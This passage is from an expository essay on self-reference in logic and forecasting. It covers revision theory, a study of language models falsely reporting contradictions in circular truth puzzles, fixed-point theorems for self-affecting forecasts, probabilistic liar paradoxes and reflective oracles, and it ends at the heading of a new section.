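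This procedure is monotone, so settled claims stay settled and no special limit rule is needed. It solves Gupta's puzzle, and the set of sentences it makes true is less complex than the set of stable truths. But it gives the same strange verdicts about numbers as near stability, and Rivello concedes that it can't naturally be read as a way of evaluating sentences with truth-value gaps. On a finite log it gives the same verdicts as ordinary revision from every start, so it also leaves A, B and C unsettled.

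### Drafting, rereading and redrafting

Suppose a model drafts several reports that refer to one another, then repeatedly checks every report against the previous draft and corrects the wrong ones. This process is a revision sequence. A draft that needs no correction is consistent, but that doesn't show that its reports are right. A truth-teller, which is a statement that it is itself true, passes the check whichever truth value the model first gave it.

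Revision theory suggests a simple test, which is to start again from different first drafts and compare the results:

| Result across first drafts | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The same value every time | The supervisor's report | The answer doesn't depend on the first draft |
| Always settles, but on different values | The truth-teller | The first draft determined the answer |
| Never settles | The liar | No answer survives rereading |
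| Settles from some starts only | A, B and C | A consistent answer exists, but redrafting may not find it |

Two starting guesses that lead to different final answers are enough to show that the answer depends on the guess, but proving that it doesn't may require checking every possible guess. Ten yes-or-no reports have 1,024 possible starting guesses, which an ordinary program can check almost instantly.

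The order of corrections matters too. Revision theory updates every claim at once, but a language model writes one claim at a time and can use corrections it has just made. If it corrects C first, then B, then A, it reaches the consistent assignment within two passes from any of the eight starts. If it corrects them in the order A, B, C, it reaches that assignment from only two starts, and from the other six it ends up alternating between two wrong drafts. A model whose drafts never settle therefore shouldn't conclude that its reports contradict one another.

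### Reports of contradictions that do not exist

Language models often draw that conclusion. Most earlier evidence about how they handle circular truth comes from knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements about one another. Such puzzles are easy to grade because, as *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) explains, a program can treat each character as a true-or-false variable and each statement as a constraint. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) studies groups of models debating the answers to 1,800 such puzzles, which have four to nine players and an additional role, the spy. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes even a two-person version as challenging.

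Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that language models don't solve these puzzles reliably. Bae points out that we can't tell from these results whether circularity is the cause. Every puzzle in those studies is circular, so there are no non-circular puzzles to compare them with, and the puzzles also differ in difficulty.

In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae generated 144 systems of four to six statements about one another's truth and selected the 56 that have exactly one consistent assignment of truth values. The models had to classify one statement in each system as true, false, underdetermined or inconsistent. The prompt defined "inconsistent" as meaning that no assignment satisfies all the conditions, so that answer was always wrong for these 56 systems. Bae calls this mistake a phantom paradox.

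Each circular system had two twins with the same solution. In the grounded twin, Bae broke the cycles by replacing some references with the values they have in the solution. For A, B and C, we could do this by changing C to "false and true". Then C is false, so B is true, so A is true. In the constraint twin, Bae expressed the original conditions as logical formulas about named variables, without mentioning truth.

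Bae tested four open models. This table shows how often each answered "inconsistent":

| Model | Circular system | Grounded twin | Constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% |

On average, the models reported a non-existent contradiction 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for grounded twins, and 36.4 points more often than for constraint twins. The gap between circular systems and grounded twins was statistically significant in every model except Llama-3.2-11B, which also called many grounded twins inconsistent. Average accuracy was 32% on circular systems and 72% on grounded twins. The gap was about as large when Bae described registers that were on or off instead of statements that were true or false, so it doesn't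 depend on the word "true".

All four models found the circular prompts slightly more predictable than the grounded ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply reacting to unusual text. Bae also tested this explanation by comparing the circular systems with grounded versions that each model found about equally predictable, and the gap was 37.1 points. This is weaker evidence, because in 159 of the 171 comparisons the matched version was the grounded twin itself.

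Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap either. The models did even worse on constraint twins, with 18% accuracy, but their most common mistake there was "underdetermined". However, the constraint format made them less likely to report real contradictions. On the 36 systems with no consistent assignment, correct answers of "inconsistent" fell from 64% to 16% when Bae rewrote the systems as constraints. This general drop in "inconsistent" answers probably accounts for part of the 36.4-point gap, so the comparison with grounded twins seems to be the better measure of the effect.

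In these systems, however, breaking the cycle also makes the answer reachable by following references. Bae tried to separate the two effects with a small set of self-referential natural-language items, only some of which are grounded. The models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often for ungrounded items than for grounded ones with the same correct value, which suggests that self-reference alone doesn't trigger that answer. But the difference was 37.5 points for false items and only 9.4 for true ones, and the ungrounded false items may have looked contradictory for other reasons.

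Individual answers were also unstable. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 answers stayed the same. The average gap on those prompts rose only slightly, from 27.3 to 30.5 points.

The four models date from 2024 and 2025 and have between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Qwen, the newest of them, made by far the fewest such mistakes on circular systems. Bae also notes that closed models or models trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles may behave differently. Newer models are good at puzzles in general. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of 255 human-written puzzles, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. But those puzzles don't isolate circular truth, so the scores don't show whether phantom paradoxes persist in newer models.

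### What happens inside the models

Bae also looked for the correct answer in the models' internal states. Bae used 64 true and 64 false statements about arithmetic to find a direction in each model's internal state that separates true statements from false ones. Bae then measured where the state lay along that direction at the end of the question, before the model wrote any reasoning.

For grounded twins, this measurement distinguished true answers from false ones fairly well, with scores between 0.69 and 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For circular systems, it scored about chance, between 0.44 and 0.51. It was also close to chance for constraint twins, where the models rarely made the mistake of reporting a contradiction. The scores therefore don't establish that models make this mistake because they haven't found the answer.

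A later analysis makes this explanation even less likely. The internal difference between circular systems and their grounded twins came almost entirely from 27 of the 56 twins, those in which a single round of following references settles the statement in question. The other 29 need two to four rounds. Yet the gap in false reports of inconsistency was 31.0 points in both groups.

Three of Bae's predictions about the models' internals failed:

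- Bae expected the later layers to keep changing the internal state more for circular systems, and found no overall difference.
- Bae expected attention to spread more widely over the prompt, and it was slightly narrower.
- Bae expected constraint twins to resemble grounded twins internally, but on the truth measurement they looked more like circular systems.

Bae trained a classifier to recognise circular systems on three models at a time and tested it on the fourth. It worked well when the fourth model was Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen, but failed on the other two. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence for the behaviour than for its cause. The models may also store the answer in a form that this measurement misses, or work it out only while writing their reasoning.

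### Do the models follow references or revise guesses?

Of the 56 circular systems, 15 reach their solution under revision from every starting guess, although Kripke's procedure settles none of them. If the models judged consistency by something like revision, they should rarely call these 15 inconsistent. Bae compared the rates of "inconsistent" answers:

| Model | 15 systems that converge | 41 that do not | Grounded twins |
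|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 63% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 53% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 13% | 1% |

Convergence made only a small difference. Bae concludes that the models' verdicts depend mainly on whether a statement can be settled by starting from unknown values and following the references, and that the models treat a failure to settle it as a sign of contradiction. Treating it that way is correct for the liar but wrong for every circular system with a solution. Bae didn't plan this comparison in advance, and it includes just 15 converging systems, so the result is only suggestive.

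A model that carried out the revisions would solve those 15 systems from any starting guess. For the other 41, revising every statement at once would fail from at least some starting guesses. Bae suggests translating such systems into constraints and passing them to an external solver, which would find the solution in all 56 cases and would also identify the systems that are contradictory.

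## Probabilities that depend on the forecast itself

No yes-or-no forecast of the contrary run is correct, because the run does the opposite of whatever it reads. If the forecaster can instead state a probability, some forecast may be correct. Suppose the run reads a forecast that it will approve with probability p, and then approves with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 0.5 is correct, even though raising the forecast makes approval less likely. Economists and philosophers spent decades studying the general question of whether there is always a forecast that remains correct once it is public.

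### The dispute over public prediction

Morgenstern thought that economic forecasts invalidate themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that he thought all predictions about society share this problem, while predictions about nature don't. A forecast of an eclipse, for example, has no effect on the moon. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led to the crimes it foretold.

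Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon replied independently the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, describes Grunberg and Modigliani's model. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, and a published forecast P changes what they expect. The actual price is then p = R(P), where R is a reaction function, and a public forecast is correct if it is a fixed point of R, meaning that R(P) = P. Simon studied election polls, which can help the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). All three found that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani inferred that publication adds no obstacle in principle, so the main difficulties of predicting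 society are those that private prediction already faces.

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on the result in the 1961 paper that founded the theory of rational expectations, although Modigliani and Simon both disapproved of that theory.

### Why a continuous reaction has a correct forecast

The 1954 proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In one dimension, the theorem is that every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point.

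Plotting the resulting probability f(p) against the forecast p shows why. Both axes run from 0 to 1, so the plot is a square, and f(p) = p along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of f starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If f is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal at least once, and the forecast is correct at every point where they meet.

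f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if f is continuous, f(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1. The graph of f(p) = 1 − p runs from the top left corner to the bottom right and meets the diagonal at p = 0.5. For forecasts over three or more outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's general theorem, which is harder to prove.

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know R completely, including how much suppliers will believe the forecast, and that the correct forecast changes with their degree of belief. Similarly, for the refund run that leans towards its forecast, the correct forecast depends on how much weight the run gives it. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the correct forecast is 0.6. If the run gives the forecast half as much weight, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p,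 the correct forecast is 0.4.

Palacio-Vera's own model has two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. When everyone fully believes the forecaster, the forecast itself coordinates people, so a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't.

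Other critics doubt that the theorem's conditions hold. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* attributes to Richard Henshel the view that social reactions are rarely continuous, so the theorem rarely applies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

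### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with several fixed points. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is correct when the product is zero, so the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the paper prints 10%, few readers panic and the probability is 10%. A printed forecast of 90% would also be correct.

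Accuracy hardly distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones here. Of all the forecasts the paper could print, the most inaccurate is 0, which leads to a probability of 0.081. Every other forecast is off by less than that. Yet the probability of a run can be anywhere from about 8% to about 95%, depending on what the paper prints. (Which of several correct forecasts a system should report is a separate problem.)

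A natural way to look for a fixed point is to start with some forecast, work out f(p), state that as the new forecast, and repeat. Starting just below or just above 0.6 leads to very different results:

| Round | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.672 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.703 |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.785 |
| 12 | 0.103 | 0.860 |
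| 16 | 0.100 | 0.892 |

Both sequences move away from 0.6, the nearest fixed point, because of the slope of f there. If a forecast is slightly off a fixed point, another round multiplies the error by roughly the slope at that point. This slope is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of the two factors that aren't zero there. At 0.1, for instance, it is 1 − 1.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.4.

| Fixed point | Slope | Effect of one round on a small error |
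|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | shrinks by 60% |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | grows by 22.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | shrinks by 36% |

The forecast 0.6 is therefore correct but unstable. A forecaster that starts at exactly 0.6 stays there, but any error, however small, moves it towards 0.1 or 0.9.

In practice, sampling error would also matter. Suppose we estimate f(0.65) for a language model by running copies of it and counting outcomes. We would have to detect a difference of only 0.01 between f(p) and p. We would need more than 8,000 runs for that difference to be twice the standard error. With a hundred runs, chance would largely determine which way the next forecast moved.

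### When there is only one correct forecast

If the slope of f is always strictly between -1 and 1, f has exactly one fixed point, and repeated forecasting converges to it from any starting forecast. This follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. The precise condition is that, for some number k below 1, changing the forecast by any amount changes the outcome's probability by at most k times that amount. Two different fixed points p and q would violate this condition, because f(p) and f(q) would be exactly as far apart as p and q. The condition also means that each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most k. For f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, k is 0.5, and starting from 0 gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, halving the distance to 0.6 each time.

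The bank-run function doesn't meet the condition because its slope is above 1 between 0.3 and about 0.77. In that range, readers' reactions amplify small changes in the forecast.

Banach's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a single fixed point. The contrary run's f(p) = 1 − p has slope −1, which is too steep to meet the condition, but it has only one fixed point. So does every continuous f that falls as p rises, because a falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once. Repeated forecasting can still fail to reach that point. In the contrary run, a forecast that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. Moving only halfway, to the midpoint between p and f(p), gives 0.5 at once. This can stop a forecast from overshooting, but it doesn't stabilise the bank run's 0.6, where the error still grows, though by about 11% a round instead of 22.5%.

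### A reaction that jumps

Now suppose that the run approves exactly when the forecast is at most one half. Then f(p) = 1 for every p up to 0.5, so those forecasts are too low, and f(p) = 0 for every p above 0.5, so those forecasts are too high. Therefore, no forecast is correct. In the picture, the graph runs along the top of the square and then jumps to the bottom without touching the diagonal.

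Reactions like this are easy to produce. A company might send requests with a forecast above 0.5 to a stricter process. If a run always picks its most probable token, f is always 0 or 1, so f must jump somewhere unless it is constant.

If f never decreases, it has a fixed point even if it has jumps, because an upward jump can't take the graph from above the diagonal to below it. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) gives an example, adapted from Jennifer Carr, of a yoga student who will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will manage it is at least one half. Credences of 0 and 1 would both be correct, so the example is a numerical version of the truth-teller.

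Small downward jumps also do little harm. If none is bigger than 0.02, some forecast is wrong by at most 0.02. This partly answers Henshel's objection. An electorate has a finite number of voters, so its reaction to a poll isn't strictly continuous, but if voters change their minds at different points, each jump is tiny. The objection is serious when many people react to the same threshold, or when a single program reacts to one.

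A correct forecast also becomes possible again if the threshold is gradual. Suppose the probability of approval falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Then a forecast of 0.5 is correct, but the forecaster has to be very precise, because stating 0.501 lowers the probability to 0.45.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can match outcomes on average without any blurring if it is allowed to randomise. Suppose it states 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The run approves after every 0.49 and rejects after every 0.51, so the average forecast is 0.5 and half the requests succeed. Perdomo proves a general version for any bounded outcome, however abruptly it reacts to the forecast. The forecaster makes n forecasts, adjusting its rule after each outcome, and then picks one of its n past rules at random for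 each new forecast. For any finite list of statistical tests that vary continuously with the forecast, it passes them all up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The word "continuously" matters because a test that separates the 0.49s from the 0.51s shows that every event forecast at 0.49 happened and none forecast at 0.51 did. For a customer with a single refund request, either forecast is still off by 0.51.

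Perdomo also warns that forecasts can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a conforming run might approve with whatever probability p the model forecasts. If the model always forecasts 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but each outcome is a coin toss. If it had forecast 0 or 1 each time, it would have predicted every outcome correctly.

### The probabilistic liar

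So far the loop has run through the stated forecast, so sealing the forecast would break it. A loop can also arise without a stated forecast, because tomorrow's run is the same model as today's and may form its own estimate. For example, it might approve exactly when its own credence that it will approve is at most one half.

Campbell-Moore describes a human case, adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her boss is insecure and will promote her only if she lacks confidence. She can't act, so she will get the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below one half. The purely logical version is the probabilistic liar, a sentence π that is equivalent to "the agent's credence in π is not above one half". (Campbell-Moore's thesis also makes π false at exactly one half, which doesn't affect the argument.)

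The trouble comes from combining two assumptions:

- **Coherence.** The agent's credences obey the probability axioms. In particular, it gives provably equivalent sentences the same credence, and if it is certain of a sentence, it gives the negation credence 0.
- **Introspection.** The agent has full knowledge of its own credences. If its credence in a sentence is above some number, it is certain that it is, and if not, it is certain that it is not.

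The sentence π is true exactly when the agent's credence in π is not above one half. Suppose its credence is above one half. By introspection, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain that π is false. By coherence, its credence in π is then 0, which is not above one half. Suppose instead that its credence is not above one half. By introspection, the agent is certain of this too, so it is certain that π is true. By coherence, its credence in π is then 1, which is above one half. Every possible credence therefore leads to a contradiction.

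Andy Egan and Adam Elga concluded that someone like Alice should never believe that her own opinions on a subject are reliably wrong, so she should doubt the story about her boss. Campbell-Moore replies that the agent can't doubt the equivalence for π, because it follows from arithmetic. Any language that contains basic arithmetic and a predicate for the agent's credences has a sentence like π, just as it has a liar sentence if it contains a truth predicate. An agent that has to cope with π anyway might as well treat Alice's case the same way.

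Most of the other responses give up some part of coherence or introspection.

### Giving up coherence

Michael Caie argues that a rational agent may have to be incoherent. On a standard view, credences are better the closer they are to the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Caie's proposal, as Campbell-Moore reports it, is to measure an agent's credences against the world as it would be if the agent had those credences. With squared distance as the measure of error, we can compare some options for π and its negation:

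| Credence in π | Credence in not-π | π is then | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | false | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | true | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | true | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | true | 0.25 |

The credences in the last row have the smallest possible error. But they add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so the most accurate pair is incoherent.

Campbell-Moore objects that Caie's standard is too demanding. In other self-referential cases, it requires an agent to have negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences. What it requires also depends on how error is measured. Campbell-Moore proposes instead that an agent use its current credences to assess possible ones.

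Caie's side can fairly reply that the alternative ignores the fact that the agent's credence determines whether π is true. The alternative also never settles on a credence. An introspective agent with credence 0.3 in π is certain that π is true, so it judges 1 to be the most accurate credence. If it adopts 1, it becomes certain that π is false and prefers 0. So neither standard gives the agent a coherent credence in π that it can keep.

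Campbell-Moore's own proposal, developed in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015), extends Kripke's construction to probability. Some sentences get a range of values instead of a single number. Suppose an agent considers ten equally likely possible worlds, and tomorrow's run approves in seven of them. Let P be "the run will approve" and Q be "my credence in P is at least 0.6". Each round marks sentences true or false in each world, starting with none marked. The credence in a sentence lies between the share of worlds that mark it true and the share that don't mark it false:

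| Round | P | Q | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

After round 1, the credence in P is exactly 0.7, which makes Q true in every world in round 2. No round marks π, because nothing determines whether the credence in π is above one half.

This construction also needs a more careful statement of introspection. In the original version, if the agent's credence in a sentence is at least r, then the agent is certain that its credence is at least r. In Campbell-Moore's version, if the sentence "the agent's credence is at least r" is *true*, then the agent is certain of it, and likewise for its negation. The change makes no difference for P and Q. For π, neither "my credence in π is above one half" nor its negation counts as true in this construction, so introspection doesn't apply and the contradiction can't arise.

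One objection is that this gives up self-knowledge exactly where it causes trouble. Campbell-Moore, following Johannes Stern's similar treatment of necessity, regards the restriction as correcting how we state the principle, not as abandoning the idea behind it. That seems fair, because the restriction comes from the theory of truth and would be there without the probabilistic liar. Another objection is that the agent isn't certain of "π or not-π", although it is a logical truth. Supervaluation solves this, as it does for truth, by giving the agent a set of ordinary probability functions that disagree about π but all give "π or not-π" probability 1.

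Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, reaches a similar position from epistemology, arguing that the rational response to the probabilistic liar is to suspend judgement and that a credal set represents this attitude better than any single number. Suspending judgement differs from having credence 0.5, as we would about a fair coin landing heads.

Revenge threatens this view too. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when the agent either suspends judgement on it or has a credence in it that is not above one half. If the agent suspends judgement and knows that it does, it can work out that the sentence is true and should be certain of it, but being certain makes the sentence false. Bowen's reply to such cases is that the agent's attitude may itself be indeterminate, so that there is no fact about whether it suspends judgement. This is coherent as a theory of belief,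 but it is hard to see how a forecaster could follow it, since the forecaster has to output something definite. A report of "between 0 and 1" is also a forecast that the run can read and react to. (Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, has an oracle report sets for a different reason, to avoid choosing among several correct forecasts.)

### Letting the probability keep changing

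Revision theories keep classical logic and ordinary probabilities but don't look for one final value. Campbell-Moore describes a rule due to Hannes Leitgeb, in which a sentence's probability at each stage is the fraction of earlier stages at which it was true. Suppose we start with a guess above one half for π:

| Stage | Probability of π | π at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1/2 (guess) | false |
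| 1 | 0/1 | true |
| 2 | 1/2 | true |
| 3 | 2/3 | false |
| 4 | 2/4 | true |
| 5 | 3/5 | false |
| 6 | 3/6 | true |
| 7 | 4/7 | false |

In truth theory, the liar sentence flips between true and false forever, but here the probability of π converges to 1/2, so the first limit stage should give π probability 1/2. A rule that carries over only values that have stopped changing wouldn't guarantee this, because the probability never stops changing. Campbell-Moore's rule does, because it also requires limit stages to preserve suitable general properties.

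Even so, the probability does not stay at 1/2. At the limit stage, π is true because its probability is not above 1/2. The count then restarts, so the next stage gives π probability 1, and the oscillation begins again. Campbell-Moore, Leon Horsten and Leitgeb define these frequencies differently beyond the finite stages.

A more basic objection is that such a number isn't a degree of belief. Whether a coin lands heads doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities, so "the coin lands heads" is true at every stage or at none, and its probability is 1 or 0. Campbell-Moore accepts this and calls the number a semantic probability, which measures how true a sentence is. To get degrees of belief, the theory can assign values to sentences in many possible worlds and weight each world by how likely the agent thinks it is.

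When a forecaster deals with the same run many times, Leitgeb's rule can be read as reporting the share of past requests that the run approved. If the run approves a request whenever this share is at most one half, it ends up approving half of all requests. The forecast is then correct as a long-run frequency, even though the run never decides at random.

### Giving up exact self-knowledge

In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) keep coherence and ask how much introspection they can add. "Typefree" means that probabilities apply to sentences about those same probabilities, with no hierarchy of levels. Their basic system has classical logic, the usual axioms for finite sums, and a rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1.

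Even modest self-knowledge turns out to be too much for this system. Suppose we add the axiom that an agent who is certain of something is certain of being certain. Let λ be the sentence "λ does not have probability 1":

1. If λ had probability 1, the agent would be certain of that by the new axiom, and hence certain that λ is false. Then λ would have probability 0, not 1.
2. So λ does not have probability 1.
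3. That is what λ says, so we have proved λ.
4. By the rule about proofs, λ has probability 1, which contradicts step 2.

The system also can't accommodate the axiom that an agent who is less than certain of something is certain of being less than certain of it. But it can accommodate the converse of the first axiom, namely that an agent who is certain of being certain of something is certain of it.

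A theory of rational belief with so little introspection may still be useful. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that their results fit Timothy Williamson's independent arguments that we are not always in a position to know our own states of mind. The result excludes only introspection as an axiom, to which the rule about proofs applies. It leaves open whether the agent's actual credences can conform to introspection. A lack of perfect introspection is also unsurprising in an AI system, because nothing guarantees that the system can read its own internal probabilities exactly.

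Paul Christiano and co-authors give up much less in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. As Campbell-Moore explains, they show that coherence is consistent with a slightly weaker form of introspection, in which an agent whose credence lies strictly between two numbers is certain that it does. The agent therefore knows its credences to within any margin of error, however small, but may not know them exactly.

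This is just enough to avoid the contradiction. If the agent's credence in π were 0.7, it would be certain that its credence is between 0.6 and 0.8, and therefore that π is false. A credence of 0.3 would fail similarly, because the agent would be certain that π is true. At exactly 0.5, the agent is certain only that its credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. All of these intervals include numbers on both sides of the threshold, so the agent can give credence 0.5 to "my credence in π is not above one half", matching its credence in π. Slight uncertainty about its own credence removes the contradiction, just as blurring the threshold does for a forecaster facing a jump.

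The objection is that such an agent reasons badly about infinitely many cases. It has credence 0.5 that its credence in π is above 0.5. If its credence in π is above 0.5, it must exceed 0.5 by more than 1/n for some whole number n. But for each particular n, the agent is certain that it doesn't. So the agent gives credence 0.5 to there being such an n, but credence 0 to each particular n being one. Campbell-Moore notes that the construction of Christiano and co-authors, like Leitgeb's at its limit stage, contains even worse cases, where the agent is certain that some number has a property but, however large n is, gives credence 0 to at least one of the first n numbers having it. The semantics with ranges of values avoids this problem, given suitable probabilities over the possible worlds.

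This is a serious flaw in a theory of ideal belief about arithmetic, but a forecaster that states its probabilities to two or three decimal places will never have to distinguish 0.5 from a number that exceeds it by less than 1/n for every positive integer n. Knowing its credences to within any chosen margin is as good as knowing them exactly. Reflective oracles and logical inductors, two mathematical models of idealised reasoners, have similar limitations at exact thresholds.

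## Idealised agents that include themselves in what they predict

Slight uncertainty about its own credences lets an agent avoid the probabilistic liar paradox. Three mathematical constructions use similar imprecision to let an agent predict a world that contains it. A reflective oracle may answer at random when a probability exactly equals a threshold. A logical inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a market whose traders can't react to arbitrarily small price differences. An embedded Bayesian agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and can use a reflective oracle to do so consistently. All three constructions assume far more computing power than any real system has.

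### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, just as a model can't forecast itself by running copies that do the same. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replace the simulation with a hypothetical device that any program can call. A query to this device consists of a program M and a threshold p. M always outputs 0 or 1, and it can toss coins and call the oracle itself. The oracle answers 1 or 0, possibly at random, and it is reflective if it meets two conditions:

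- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. An answer of 1 therefore means that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most p.

A program can use these answers to forecast another program's output. It queries the threshold 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries locate the probability to within about 0.001, even if the other program is using the same method to forecast the first.

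Now take a program that asks whether it will itself output 1 with probability at least one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q:

| q | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer that the conditions require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always 1 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always 1 | no |
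| 0.5 | 0.5 | either | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | always 0 | no |

Only q = 0.5 works. A probability of exactly one half is both at least and at most one half, so no answer is false, even though the program contradicts every answer it receives.

This is a weaker result than a fixed point of the reaction function, which stays correct after the forecaster states it. The oracle describes the probability of the program's output before anyone knows how the oracle's coin will land. Anyone who knows the oracle's answer can predict the output with certainty.

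The contrary program can't make the oracle inconsistent by querying it more than once. Suppose it queries the oracle twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. Each answer is independently 1 with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q². The oracle is consistent if q is about 0.71, because this probability is then one half. For a program that outputs whatever the oracle answers, q = 0, q = 0.5 and q = 1 are all consistent, so consistency doesn't determine q.

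### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets both conditions for every query at once. The proof starts with two infinite tables of guesses. One lists the probability that each program outputs 1, and the other lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. A rule then revises both tables. It calculates each program's probability from the program's next step. After a fair coin toss, for example, it averages the probabilities for the two continuations. It calculates the oracle's probabilities from the two conditions. Any pair of tables that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle.

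Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as a program's probability passes the threshold. At the threshold, however, the conditions allow every value of q from 0 to 1. When we plotted a reaction that jumps, its graph passed from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Allowing every value at the threshold fills the gap with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that allow a range of values, so it guarantees a fixed point here.

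The proof doesn't show how to compute the oracle. Its answers can be computed for a finite set of n queries if each program calls the oracle at most B times, and only on queries in the set. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, gives the oracle's answers. The contrary program that calls the oracle once becomes a game with three players.

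Fallenstein and colleagues' full oracle is harder to compute because its conditions also cover programs that may run forever. It must answer 1 for every program that outputs 1 and 0 for every program that outputs 0, which no algorithm that always halts can do. But Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2016 result that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. This means a program can produce approximations that converge to that oracle, though there is no general way to tell how close the current one is.

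### Agents that use the oracle

An agent with two possible actions can choose between them with a single query to the oracle. It asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, then takes the action the answer indicates. When several such agents interact, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that they play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If either player favoured one side, the other could exploit that, so both choose heads with probability one half, and the oracle provides the randomness.

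An earlier post, Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014), presents the idea behind reflective oracles as a weakened truth predicate. Given two suitable sentences that can't both be true, the predicate picks out the true one, but its value is arbitrary if neither is true. In games with several equilibria, the agents' preferences don't determine which one they play. In the comments on the post, Fallenstein agreed that this choice "gets outsourced to the oracle". A reflective oracle thus guarantees a consistent set of predictions but gives no reason to prefer one such set to another.

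### Logical inductors

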